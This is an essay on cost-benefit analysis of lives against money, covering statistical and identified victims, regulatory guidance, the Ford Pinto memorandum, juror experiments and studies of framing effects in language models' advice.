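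Hammitt and Treich show that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on whether people know who faces the risk, even when nobody is certain to die. Their example has a project that puts two equally wealthy people at risk. With invented figures, suppose each has $100,000 and would certainly survive without the project, and money is worthless to the dead. The project adds an average risk of death of 10 percent. If they know only the average, each needs $11,111 to accept the project. Now suppose they learn that one faces a 20 percent risk and the other faces none. The first needs $25,000 and the second needs nothing, an average of $12,500. A project that earned each of them $12,000 would pass before they learned this and fail afterwards, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

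The average goes up because the compensation people need rises faster than the risk. People who are likely to die have less use for money, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. Someone already compensated for the first 10 percent is also richer, and so wants more for the next 10.

For the same reason, what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to bear it move apart as the risk gets larger. The table applies Hammitt and Treich's simplest model to someone with $1 million. (The model makes the value of a statistical life equal to the person's wealth, which is far too low, so only the pattern matters.)

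| Added risk of death | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | $4 | $4 |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $111,111 |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 90 percent | $900,000 | $9 million |
| Certain death | $1 million | No sum is enough |

An analyst can ask how much people would pay to avoid a risk or how much they would demand to accept it. People can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount. The choice of question makes almost no difference for the residents' risk of 4 in a million, but it makes a large difference for a person who faces certain death.

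Suppose a blood test identified the eight residents whom the pollutant would kill. The other 1,999,992 would pay nothing for the limit, since it would do nothing for them, while the eight would pay everything they had. If that came to $1 million each, the benefit would fall from $96 million to $8 million, and the limit would fail by a wide margin. If the analyst instead asked how much money the eight would accept to go without the limit, no sum would be enough, and the limit would pass however many jobs were lost.

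Hammitt and Treich find that information about how much a policy changes each person's risk generally makes a cost-benefit analysis more favourable to whatever the analyst treats as the starting point. Analysts usually start from the present situation and ask what the winners would pay for a new policy and what the losers would accept as compensation. Knowing more about who gains and loses then makes the benefits look smaller and the costs larger. If the analyst instead treats the policy as something people are already entitled to, the same information makes it harder to justify abandoning the policy. When people also differ in their initial risk, the information can favour either the starting point or the alternative.

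Cost-benefit analysis has no general bias towards identified people. Hammitt and Treich add that ordinary altruism would not create one, because someone who cares about other people's safety also cares what that safety costs them. In their model, average expected welfare is the same whether or not anyone knows who is at risk.

They warn that interested parties could exploit the effect by publishing or withholding information about who is at risk. An agency that values every expected death at $12 million is largely protected, because its total is $96 million with or without the blood test. But economists justify that figure only for small risks, and nobody facing certain death would accept it as a fair price. An advisor should therefore always give the number of expected deaths as well as their dollar value, since the number does not depend on who has taken a test.

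### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the original 2003 version, OMB asks agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. In November 2023, OMB replaced it with a longer version that added new options, including weights based on the falling value of extra income as people get richer, as described in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. The guidance now in force therefore includes no formula for weighting gains and losses to different groups.

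The 2023 version also set a lower discount rate of 2 percent for most effects. At that rate, the air limit's benefit would be worth about $86 million, and the limit would pass. The return to the 2003 version therefore makes it harder to justify policies whose benefits arrive slowly.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026 when, in a rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. These two pollutants had accounted for most of the monetised benefits of its air rules. EPA (2026) argued that the earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", citing doubts about how harmful low concentrations are and about using one national average for the benefit per ton of pollution removed. The agency says it will keep measuring emissions. In *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026),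 a spokesperson told Axios that not monetising health effects is different from not valuing them. EPA plans to resume monetising them once it has better models.

The turbine analysis still gives costs in dollars, and estimates that the rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million by 2032 at a 3 percent discount rate. It reports changes in pollution only in tons, such as a net reduction of 15 to 296 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032. It describes the illnesses the pollutants can cause but doesn't estimate how many people will fall ill or die. A report on the air limit in the same style would list $80 million in lost earnings and some number of tons, and an official could read all of it without learning that about eight people would die.

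Resources for the Future replies that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its estimates for decades, and that the new analysis has only a few lines on the uncertainty in its cost figures. Both criticisms seem fair. If single figures make the science look too certain, an analyst can publish a range. Removing the dollar value from only one side does not make the comparison more honest, because many readers will treat a missing number as zero. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants would sacrifice health benefits worth more than twice the savings EPA estimated.

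HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising policies and projects, replaced all earlier editions in February. Under the new edition, a single headline figure no longer decides whether a proposal is good value. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, decision-makers should consider distributional effects alongside monetised results, effects without a money value, risk, and the cost to the public sector. Older guidance, quoted in a paper for the Department for Transport, called weighting "challenging" and asked analysts who used it to show the unweighted results too. For the air limit, that would mean reporting both a net benefit of $16 million and a weighted net loss of $13 million. In May 2026, the department published a study of how to use weights in transport appraisal.

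The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. NICE's *Our principles* states that it cannot apply the "rule of rescue", the desire to help an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. Money spent on one treatment is unavailable for others, so NICE also wants to consider the patients who would miss out, including people "who are not known and not represented". It makes exceptions for some groups, and a separate programme for very rare diseases accepts treatments that cost far more for the health they provide.

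In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) consider the defence that people may feel better off living in a community that visibly values life, which could justify some of the extra cost of rescuing identifiable people. But they also object that it is unfair to favour someone merely for being identifiable.

NICE's argument applies only partly to the air limit. The health service has a limited budget, so an expensive rescue takes care away from other patients. Keeping the plant open does not use up a safety budget. But like those patients, the residents who would die are unknown and unrepresented. They are unlikely to come to a public hearing, whereas the workers and their union probably will.

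### Compensation that nobody pays

The air limit passes the compensation test because the residents *could* pay the workers $80 million. If they don't, 2 million residents each gain something worth $48 and 400 workers each lose $200,000. The net benefit is the same either way, so the official cannot tell from it whether anyone will compensate the workers.

Compensating the workers would also have costs. Somebody has to collect the money, decide who qualifies and handle appeals, and taxes can discourage work. If these costs came to more than $8 per resident, the residents could no longer compensate the workers in full and still be better off.

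US trade policy provides some evidence on whether losers are compensated. Since 1962, a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance has offered retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local areas that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household income fell by about $490 per adult. Government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person, and only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Most of the rest came through ordinary programmes such as health insurance, pensions and disability benefits.

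The programme seems to have helped the workers it accepted. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones, and estimated that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. So the main problem may have been that the programme reached few of the losers. Its legal authority lapsed in July 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers.

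Evidence from pollution rules is closer to the air-limit example. Reed Walker (2013) followed workers in plants that came under stricter regulation after the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. Together they lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly because they spent time out of work or found jobs that paid less. Walker notes that these losses were small compared with the estimated benefits of the amendments, but a net benefit overall does not compensate the workers who lost earnings.

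EPA cautions that the effect of a regulation on jobs is hard to predict. A plant may cut production, but it may also hire people to run new equipment. The invented example assumes that the plant will close and that each worker will lose $200,000. In a real case, both assumptions would need evidence, as would the estimate of eight deaths.

An advisor can treat the limit alone and the limit with guaranteed compensation as separate options. If the compensation is complete and cheap to deliver, the combined option comes close to a Pareto improvement and largely avoids the argument about weights. If nobody has the money or the legal authority to pay, the advisor should say that the limit passes only a hypothetical test.

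### Deaths among the workers

So far the example has weighed deaths against earnings, but losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) matched employment records from Pennsylvania with death records. Among men who had held their jobs for years and then lost them in mass layoffs, death rates in the year after the layoff were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The increase shrank over time, but was still 10 to 15 percent after twenty years. Men who lost more earnings tended to have larger increases in mortality.

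These figures could reverse the result for the air limit. Suppose a worker at the plant normally has a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, so that about 16 of the 400 would die over ten years anyway. If their risk rose by 50 to 100 percent in the first year and by 10 to 15 percent in each of the next nine, closing the plant would cause between two and four extra deaths. At $12 million each, these deaths would add roughly $27 million to $45 million to the cost, and the limit would fail the cost-benefit test even without distributional weights. About 1.3 extra deaths would be enough to wipe out the $16 million net benefit.

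This estimate may be too high for the plant in the example. The Pennsylvania men lost their jobs between 1980 and 1986, when heavy industry there was in steep decline. A worker who quickly finds similar work may face much less danger. A Swedish study of plant closures by Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that men's mortality rose 44 percent over the first four years, but found no overall increase among women. The $96 million benefit estimate is also incomplete because it leaves out asthma attacks, hospital visits and other non-fatal harm from the pollutant.

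The deaths among the workers would be statistical, like those among the residents. The government has all 400 names, but nobody can say which workers would die because the plant closed. A summary that compares "eight lives" with "400 jobs" leaves out these deaths. An advisor that counts statistical deaths among the residents should also look for them among the workers, and should say so if it has no good estimate.

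## Business decisions: grave harm to a few, small harm to many

Unlike the official deciding on the air limit, a company that leaves out a safety part or adds a fee keeps the money at stake, while other people bear the harm. The harm may be severe for a few customers, as when a car's fuel tank catches fire, or slight for all of them, as with a small fee. In both cases, an AI model advising the company works for one side of the trade-off.

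### What the Pinto memorandum was for

The best-known case of a company weighing money against lives is a 1973 Ford memorandum on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes. It compared the costs and benefits of a change to vehicles' fuel systems. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
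| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.6 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

In the usual story, Ford knew that the Pinto, a cheap small car, tended to catch fire when hit from behind, but left it unchanged after calculating that letting people burn would cost less than spending $11 a car. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the car notorious, and a teaching case from the business school AGSM still presents Ford's cost-benefit memorandum as the reason the company did not modify it.

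The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Viscusi, citing Schwartz, explains that the memorandum dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was considering a new rule, and Ford used the figures to argue against that rule. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks from every manufacturer.

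Readers could have spotted part of the mistake from the numbers. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws heavily on Schwartz, puts Ford's 1978 recall of the Pinto and a sister model at about 1.4 million vehicles, so the memorandum's 12.5 million could not all have been Pintos. The Pinto also went on sale in 1970, so a 1973 memorandum cannot explain its original design. Even Mother Jones' reprint of the calculation, *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), included the "Static Rollover Test" in its heading.

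The 180 deaths were not a forecast for the Pinto either. NHTSA counted 26 fire deaths in 38 Pinto crashes, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7 percent below the average for cars of its size in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. But in Ford's own figures for 1975 to 1980, the Pinto's death rate in rear-end crashes with fires was about 22 percent above that of comparable cars. This comparison is rough because those cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine rather than its fuel tank at the back, and because Ford had modified the later Pintos.

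Even with the story corrected, there is evidence against Ford. Mother Jones reported that crash tests before the launch had shown that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel system, and that managers went ahead because the factory tooling was ready. In 1972, a car hit a Pinto stopped on a freeway. The fire killed the driver and badly injured a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In the lawsuit that followed, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. The courts later cut this to $3.5 million.

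Viscusi mainly criticizes the memorandum for valuing a death at $200,000, which he considers far too low. He traces the figure to typical court awards, although NHTSA had published almost the same number in 1972 as its estimate of what a road death cost society. Either way, it mostly reflected lost earnings, not what people would pay to be safer. With the other figures unchanged, the fuel-system change would have been worthwhile at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi cites a median estimate of $7 million in 2000 dollars for the value of a statistical life, or roughly $1.8 million at 1973 prices, which is well above that threshold.

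The same table also means different things for a regulator and a carmaker. Governments routinely require this kind of analysis when a regulator is deciding whether every new car should have an $11 part. But when a carmaker is deciding whether to fix a known fault in its own product, it may keep the savings while its customers burn. The legend turned a regulatory analysis into a carmaker's analysis of whether to fix its own fault.

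### Jurors who punished the calculation

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi also examined whether jurors object to such calculations even when a company does them properly. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The company had not adopted a safer design, which would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the problem in new cars.

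Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. Each person saw only one version of the case. In a follow-up with 206 people, Viscusi (2002) varied what the company had done with its analysis and how the company defended it.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
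| Valued each death at $800,000, the amount of the compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each death at $3 million, the regulator's figure at the time | No fewer | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by one of its engineers | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company made the same design decision in every version, yet the median award was ten times as high when the company had used the regulator's value as when it had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million acted as an anchor. Jurors who wanted to make the company care more about safety than it already did would have to name a higher figure.

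Explaining the purpose of the analysis seemed to help, but it only brought the median award back to what it was with no analysis. The drop from 85 to 76 percent could also be due to chance, since the follow-up had only about a hundred people per version.

MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that nobody should find the result surprising after the Pinto controversy, which the paper described as being about an $11 alteration "in each Ford Pinto". The legend thus appeared even in an academic debate about whether jurors judge such analyses fairly. It probably also appears many times in an AI model's training data, so the model should check what the memorandum covered before citing it to a company as a warning.

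### Whether the jurors were wrong

Viscusi thinks the jurors made a serious mistake. No car is perfectly safe, so every manufacturer has to stop spending on safety at some point. If juries punish the companies that write down their reasons, companies will stop writing them down, and perhaps stop thinking carefully about safety.

General Motors may be an example. For years it failed to fix an ignition switch that it eventually linked to 13 deaths. Viscusi could find no company analysis of whether a recall was worthwhile, and he admits that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits explains its absence. At $9.1 million per death, the value the US Department of Transportation then used, the deaths alone would have counted as $118 million, against an estimated $100 million for the recall. A proper calculation would therefore have favoured fixing the switch.

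Jurors also see the decision only after somebody has been hurt. In a case about a passenger injured when someone pressed an escalator's stop button, a judge observed that the victim comes to court as "a person, not a probability". The people the button has protected do not come to court.

The jurors have a stronger case than Viscusi allows. The safer design would have saved ten lives for $40 million, or $4 million each, which is too expensive if a life is valued at $3 million. But *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi, 2000) puts most estimates between $3 million and $9 million. At $5 million per life, the safer design was worth $50 million, and the company should have adopted it. A juror could reasonably have thought so without rejecting cost-benefit analysis. This would justify blaming the company in every version, but not blaming it more for using a higher value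 of life.

The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that did no analysis thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant, while the company that did one expected ten people to die and went ahead. People generally blame someone more for causing harm knowingly than through carelessness, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors were punishing the calculation or the knowledge. If they were punishing the knowledge, Viscusi's worry remains, because a company can reduce its penalty by not investigating.

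Another objection is that the company in the experiment made the trade-off for its customers. Viscusi defends the value of a statistical life against the charge of immorality by pointing out that it comes from the choices of the people at risk. In the experiment, each customer faced an extra risk of about 1 in 10,000 so that the car could cost $400 less to make, and nothing in the case suggested that they knew about the risk.

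Viscusi accepts that markets produce the right amount of safety only when buyers understand the risks. A buyer who knew about the electrical system and preferred to save $400 would have little to complain about, but one who did not know, and paid the same price as for a safer car, would have good reason to complain. So would a passenger like Grimshaw, who had not chosen the car.

The jurors' answers partly fit this objection. They were most lenient towards a company that said it had rejected the design because of the extra cost to consumers, and that it had made other changes that might save more lives for less money. But that version changed both the company's motive and its safety record, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

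Customers may also judge a defect differently from a missing safety feature. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When a reformulated product increased the risk by only 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it, and the rest wanted a discount of $2.86. Viscusi would still use the ordinary value of a statistical life for defects unless someone shows that these customers aren't just overreacting to risk. An advisor should at least tell the company that its customers may feel a defect takes something away from them.

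The jurors had good reason to care who gained and who knew about the risk, but much less reason to impose the largest penalty on the company that put the highest value on its customers' lives.

To encourage honest analysis, Viscusi proposes a rule that would stop plaintiffs from using a company's calculation against it if the calculation followed federal methods and values. A company that rejected a safety measure its own analysis favoured would get no protection. Without such a rule, a company may well prefer a report that doesn't mention deaths, and may ask an AI advisor to write one. The advisor should refuse to omit the expected number of deaths, because it is the fact that matters most to the decision.

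### Taking a little from each of many people

A company can also profit by imposing a small loss on a large number of people. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022), in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses*, studied how readily people do this. They put 640 students into groups of 32, in which everyone earned money for completing tasks. In each group, 16 members could then anonymously take half of the other 16's earnings, which came to about €100, or a third, a tenth or nothing. The experimenters carried out the decision of one of these "robbers" in each group.

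More than half of the robbers took the maximum, over 80 percent took at least a third, and almost all took something. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the study, *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses*, those who took the maximum also decided faster on average than those who took less.

The same students were fairly generous to individuals. When they could divide €10 with one other person who could not retaliate, they typically gave some of it away.

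*Selfish to the Masses*, an account of the study by one of its researchers, suggests that people can dislike inequality in both situations and still behave this way if they compare their own share of the total with the average share of everyone else. Someone who keeps all of a €10 prize and leaves the other person nothing gains €10 and creates a gap of 100 percentage points. If a robber and 16 victims start with €10 each and the robber takes half of each victim's money, the robber ends up with €90 of the €170, or 53 percent, and each victim has €5, or about 3 percent. The robber gains €80, eight times as much, but the gap is only 50 points.

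The experiment does not show that people find it easier to harm many than to harm one, because the amount of money changed along with the number of victims. The robbers were tempted by about €100 and the people dividing a prize by only €10. Many of the robbers might also have taken €100 from one person. Each robber also knew that the experimenters would probably carry out somebody else's decision, which may have made taking the money feel less serious. The victims lost up to half of their earnings, a much larger share than most customers lose to a fee.

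People may also judge a harm less severely when several victims share it. In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016) asked 127 people about a dentist who postpones the appointments of one, three or ten patients in pain in order to go on a fishing trip. On average, participants thought a single patient should get at least $2,562 in compensation, but each of three patients $981 and each of ten $1,444. They were also less willing to see the dentist sued or suspended when there was more than one victim.

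Total compensation still rose, from $2,562 for one patient to about $2,900 for three and $14,400 for ten. So participants did not think the harm to ten people was smaller overall, although they wanted milder sanctions for it. The milder sanctions might be reasonable, because a dentist could easily treat one patient before leaving but would have to cancel the trip to treat ten.

A second experiment, with 91 people, removed this difference. In its scenario, a financial adviser forgets to sell some shares before going to meet a friend, and each client loses $2,500. Participants' ratings of the harm, the adviser's guilt and the breach of trust averaged 6.3 out of 10 when one client was affected and 5.6 when five were. Whether the five clients knew each other made no clear difference.

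Konis and colleagues then tested the victims' own reactions. They gave 81 Israeli students false results on a reasoning test and afterwards admitted the deception. Some students learned that everyone had received false results, while others learned that the researchers had chosen to deceive them because of their answers to a personality test. The second group judged the deception more immoral (2.9 against 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 5). But being singled out for their personalities gave these students a separate reason to be offended.

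The evidence that sharing a harm makes it seem milder is suggestive at best. The samples were small, the main results of the second and third experiments barely reached statistical significance, and only the case of the deceived students involved more than ten victims. Konis and colleagues ask whether the effect would hold for a case like Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which affected millions of owners.

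### Why the customers stay quiet

Customers who each lose a little may do nothing even if they are angry. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group shares an interest, each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and one member's contribution hardly affects the outcome. So each member does best by leaving the work to others.

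Suppose a phone company adds a $4 annual "service charge" to the bills of its 3 million customers, costing them $12 million in total. A $100,000 campaign could get the charge removed, saving them $120 for every dollar spent. But each customer would save only $4, whether or not they paid for the campaign. Even a twenty-minute call to dispute the charge isn't worth making for anyone who values an hour at more than $12.

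According to Olson, a member of a group will act alone only if their own gain exceeds the whole cost. A business customer with 50,000 phone lines, charged $4 for each, would save $200,000 if the charge were dropped, so it might pay for the campaign itself. The other customers would then benefit for free. When many people each lose a little, they usually need a separate reason to join an organized effort, such as compulsory membership or services that only members receive. A class action can also solve the problem, because a lawyer who gets a share of $12 million has a large stake in the result.

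The company has no such difficulty, because it receives the full $12 million and can spend part of it on lawyers and lobbyists. The 400 workers in the air-limit example can also organise more easily, because each has so much to lose.

People sometimes join campaigns out of anger or principle when they have nothing to gain personally, so Olson's argument does not prove that the customers will stay quiet. But it does mean that the company can learn very little from their silence. If 3,000 customers complain, a manager might report that 99.9 percent accepted the charge, when most of the others may never have noticed it or may have decided that $4 was not worth a phone call.

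### Advising a company about the fee

The company's accounts would show the charge as a $12 million gain, but the charge by itself creates no gain for the company and its customers combined, since it only moves money from the customers to the company. An advisor should give both results. If the manager says the money will pay for something customers value, such as better coverage, the advisor should count that benefit separately and ask whether the company would provide it without the charge.

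The average can also hide larger losses. Suppose the charge pushes 1 percent of the customers into an overdraft, and their banks charge them $35 each. Those 30,000 people each lose $39 instead of $4, and the customers as a whole lose $13.05 million while the company gains $12 million. The manager may not know this will happen. The customers could point it out, but they are absent from the conversation, as were the people who would later ride in the cars in Viscusi's cases. The advisor therefore has to ask who would lose more than the average, and say plainly if the company has no data on this.

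It helps to compare the charge with a $4 increase in the advertised price. If the company expects to make $12 million from a charge that appears only on the bill, but $7 million from an advertised increase because some customers would leave, then $5 million of the expected revenue depends on customers not noticing the charge. The manager could learn this from the company's own forecasts. The same test applies to the dangerous car, where the question is how many buyers would still choose it if the company told them about the 1-in-10,000 risk and the $400 saving.

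The advisor also has to separate options the company may weigh from those the law forbids. US law requires carmakers to report known safety defects to the regulator, however the costs and benefits compare. In 2015, when Viscusi wrote, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations was $35 million, far below the $118 million at which he valued the 13 deaths linked to the ignition switch. A company that treated the penalty as a price might conclude that concealing the defect was cheaper. The advisor should say that the law requires a report and then help compare the lawful ways of fixing the problem, rather than list concealment as an option with an expected cost of $35 million.

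A fee can be unlawful even if each person loses only a little. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfair practices, a small harm to a large number of people can count as a substantial injury. A misleading charge can also be illegal as deception, even if nobody loses more than $4. The advisor should raise this before it compares revenues, because the company may not be allowed to collect the $12 million.

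If the charge is lawful and customers can see it before they buy, the company may reasonably decide to impose it. Businesses raise prices all the time, and an advisor does not have to treat every dollar a company gains from its customers as a wrong. The advisor can describe the charge as "$4 a year for each of 3 million customers, or $12 million in total", add what it knows about the overdrafts, and leave the decision to the manager.

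## How wording and identified victims change models' advice

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the best-known experiment on framing. Students chose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

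Someone who cared only about the outcomes would choose the same programme in both versions. AI models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the same inconsistency. If so, an official could get different advice on the air limit depending on whether they asked about eight lives saved or eight deaths.

### Gambles described as gains or losses

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models the disease problem and three similar ones in November 2026. The similar problems involved a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm and 600 hectares threatened by wildfire. In each problem, a safe option saved one third for certain, and a gamble saved either everything or nothing. The researchers worded every problem both as gains and as losses, and ran each version 30 times.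 In some runs, the model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

| Model | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
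| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often when the problem mentioned losses. Four of the six gaps were larger than the 50-point gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students, though the models answered a different mix of problems. The disease problem is famous, so the models' training data may have included it. But it supplied only a quarter of the answers, so it could not have produced a gap of more than 25 points by itself.

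The gap shrank in every model that could read two cards, and GPT-4.1's almost disappeared with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's shrank at first and then grew back to 66 points. It is hard to tell how much the extra information helped, because the format of the request also changed when cards became available, and most of the cards listed drawbacks of the gamble. A model that reads several reasons to avoid a gamble may choose the safe option under either wording, which would close the gap without making the model less sensitive to wording.

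Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four problems to 198 students. The gap was 19 points when students opened at most one card before deciding, and there was no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open and always saw the gain problems first, so this does not show that the cards made them more consistent.

All six models had to answer directly, and models that reason before answering may be steadier. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between simple gambles for money. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as someone maximising the expected payoff would, whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more sensitive than the human participants to the difference between gains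 and losses. Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the contrast.

This result probably has less bearing on the disease problem than it seems to. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches to the opposite option when gains become losses. That criterion suits a test in which winning $100 becomes losing $100, but not one in which the same outcome is described differently. A model could meet it and still change its answer when "saved" is reworded as "die".

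The format of the risk information also affected models' choices. Ge and colleagues described some gambles by their probabilities and others by a list of payoffs from 20 or 100 past tries. The leading conversational models' choices differed greatly between the two formats, and the leading reasoning models' choices differed moderately. Evidence about an air pollutant can take either form, as a risk of 4 in a million or as a table of deaths by year.

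### When the question asks for advice

Few officials have to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested choices closer to real use. In each of its 240 scenarios, somebody is considering a medical treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal claim. The scenario gives either the chance of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 or 80 percent) or the matching chance of not getting it, such as an 80 percent chance of success or a 20 percent chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

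Models' answers differed in 32.4 percent of 6,644 matched cases, depending on whether the prompt gave the chance of success or the chance of failure. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63 percent. The most common change from the success wording to the failure wording was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two made up 92 percent of all changes, so when the answer changed, the failure wording nearly always made it more negative. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They also found that answers to the failure wording were more directive and presented the action as riskier.

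The low rate of direct reversals is only mildly reassuring, because an official who hears "the evidence does not settle this" will probably keep looking into a proposal, while one who hears "do not do this" may drop it.

Some of the variation would have occurred even with identical wording, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues measured this in three of the models, using prompts phrased more like a user's. Answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time when the prompts were identical and 34.3 percent of the time between the two wordings.

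GPT-4o-mini was the least stable of the seven models, changing its answer in 63.3 percent of cases. The rate was 33.4 percent for GPT-5, 22.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' gambles, changed its answer in 32.6 percent of cases here. Its rate was 14.1 percent on the more conversational prompts, in a smaller set of 32 scenarios. Calculating well about money evidently does not guarantee consistent advice when the wording changes.

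### Restating the probability

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the same three models. In the first, they restated the probability in a standard form that gave both outcomes, such as a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure, whichever one the user had mentioned. The share of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as when the models answered identical prompts repeatedly. In the second, they told the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its answer on them, which lowered the share only to 22.8 percent.

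The first remedy was almost certain to have some success, because the two prompts become nearly identical once both contain the same pair of numbers. It is still useful, because a program can apply it before the model sees the question. For the air limit, the program would reword a question about lives saved and a question about deaths so that both state that the limit has a 4 in a million chance of saving a given resident's life and a 999,996 in a million chance of making no difference to whether they survive. Nobody has shown that the remedy works for probabilities this small, since the lowest probability in the experiment was 20 percent.

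Advice can be consistent and still be bad. Because the scenarios had no right answers, the experiment could not show whether restating the odds improved the models' advice. Restating the odds also addresses only equivalence framing, so it does not help when a question leaves out the 400 workers.

### A named child or millions of hungry people

The largest test of the identified-victim effect in models adapts the donation experiments in which people read about either Rokia or hunger statistics. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports 51,955 trials on 16 models, run in March and April 2026. In the first of ten experiments, a model had $5 to donate and read about either one named child or food shortages affecting millions. Models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the millions, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

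Raiyan calls this about twice the human effect for a single victim, but the comparison seems to mix two scales. The human figure of 0.10 from the 2016 pooled analysis is a correlation, which corresponds to about 0.20 standard deviations. On the same scale, the models' average was close to the human one, which may itself be mostly due to publication bias. The models' average is also uncertain. In an appendix, Raiyan splits the same trials by temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The effect was 0.24 at the lowest setting but only 0.10 at the higher one, which Raiyan used for most of the trials.

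The average matters less than the differences between models:

| Model | Average gift to the named child | Average gift to the millions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
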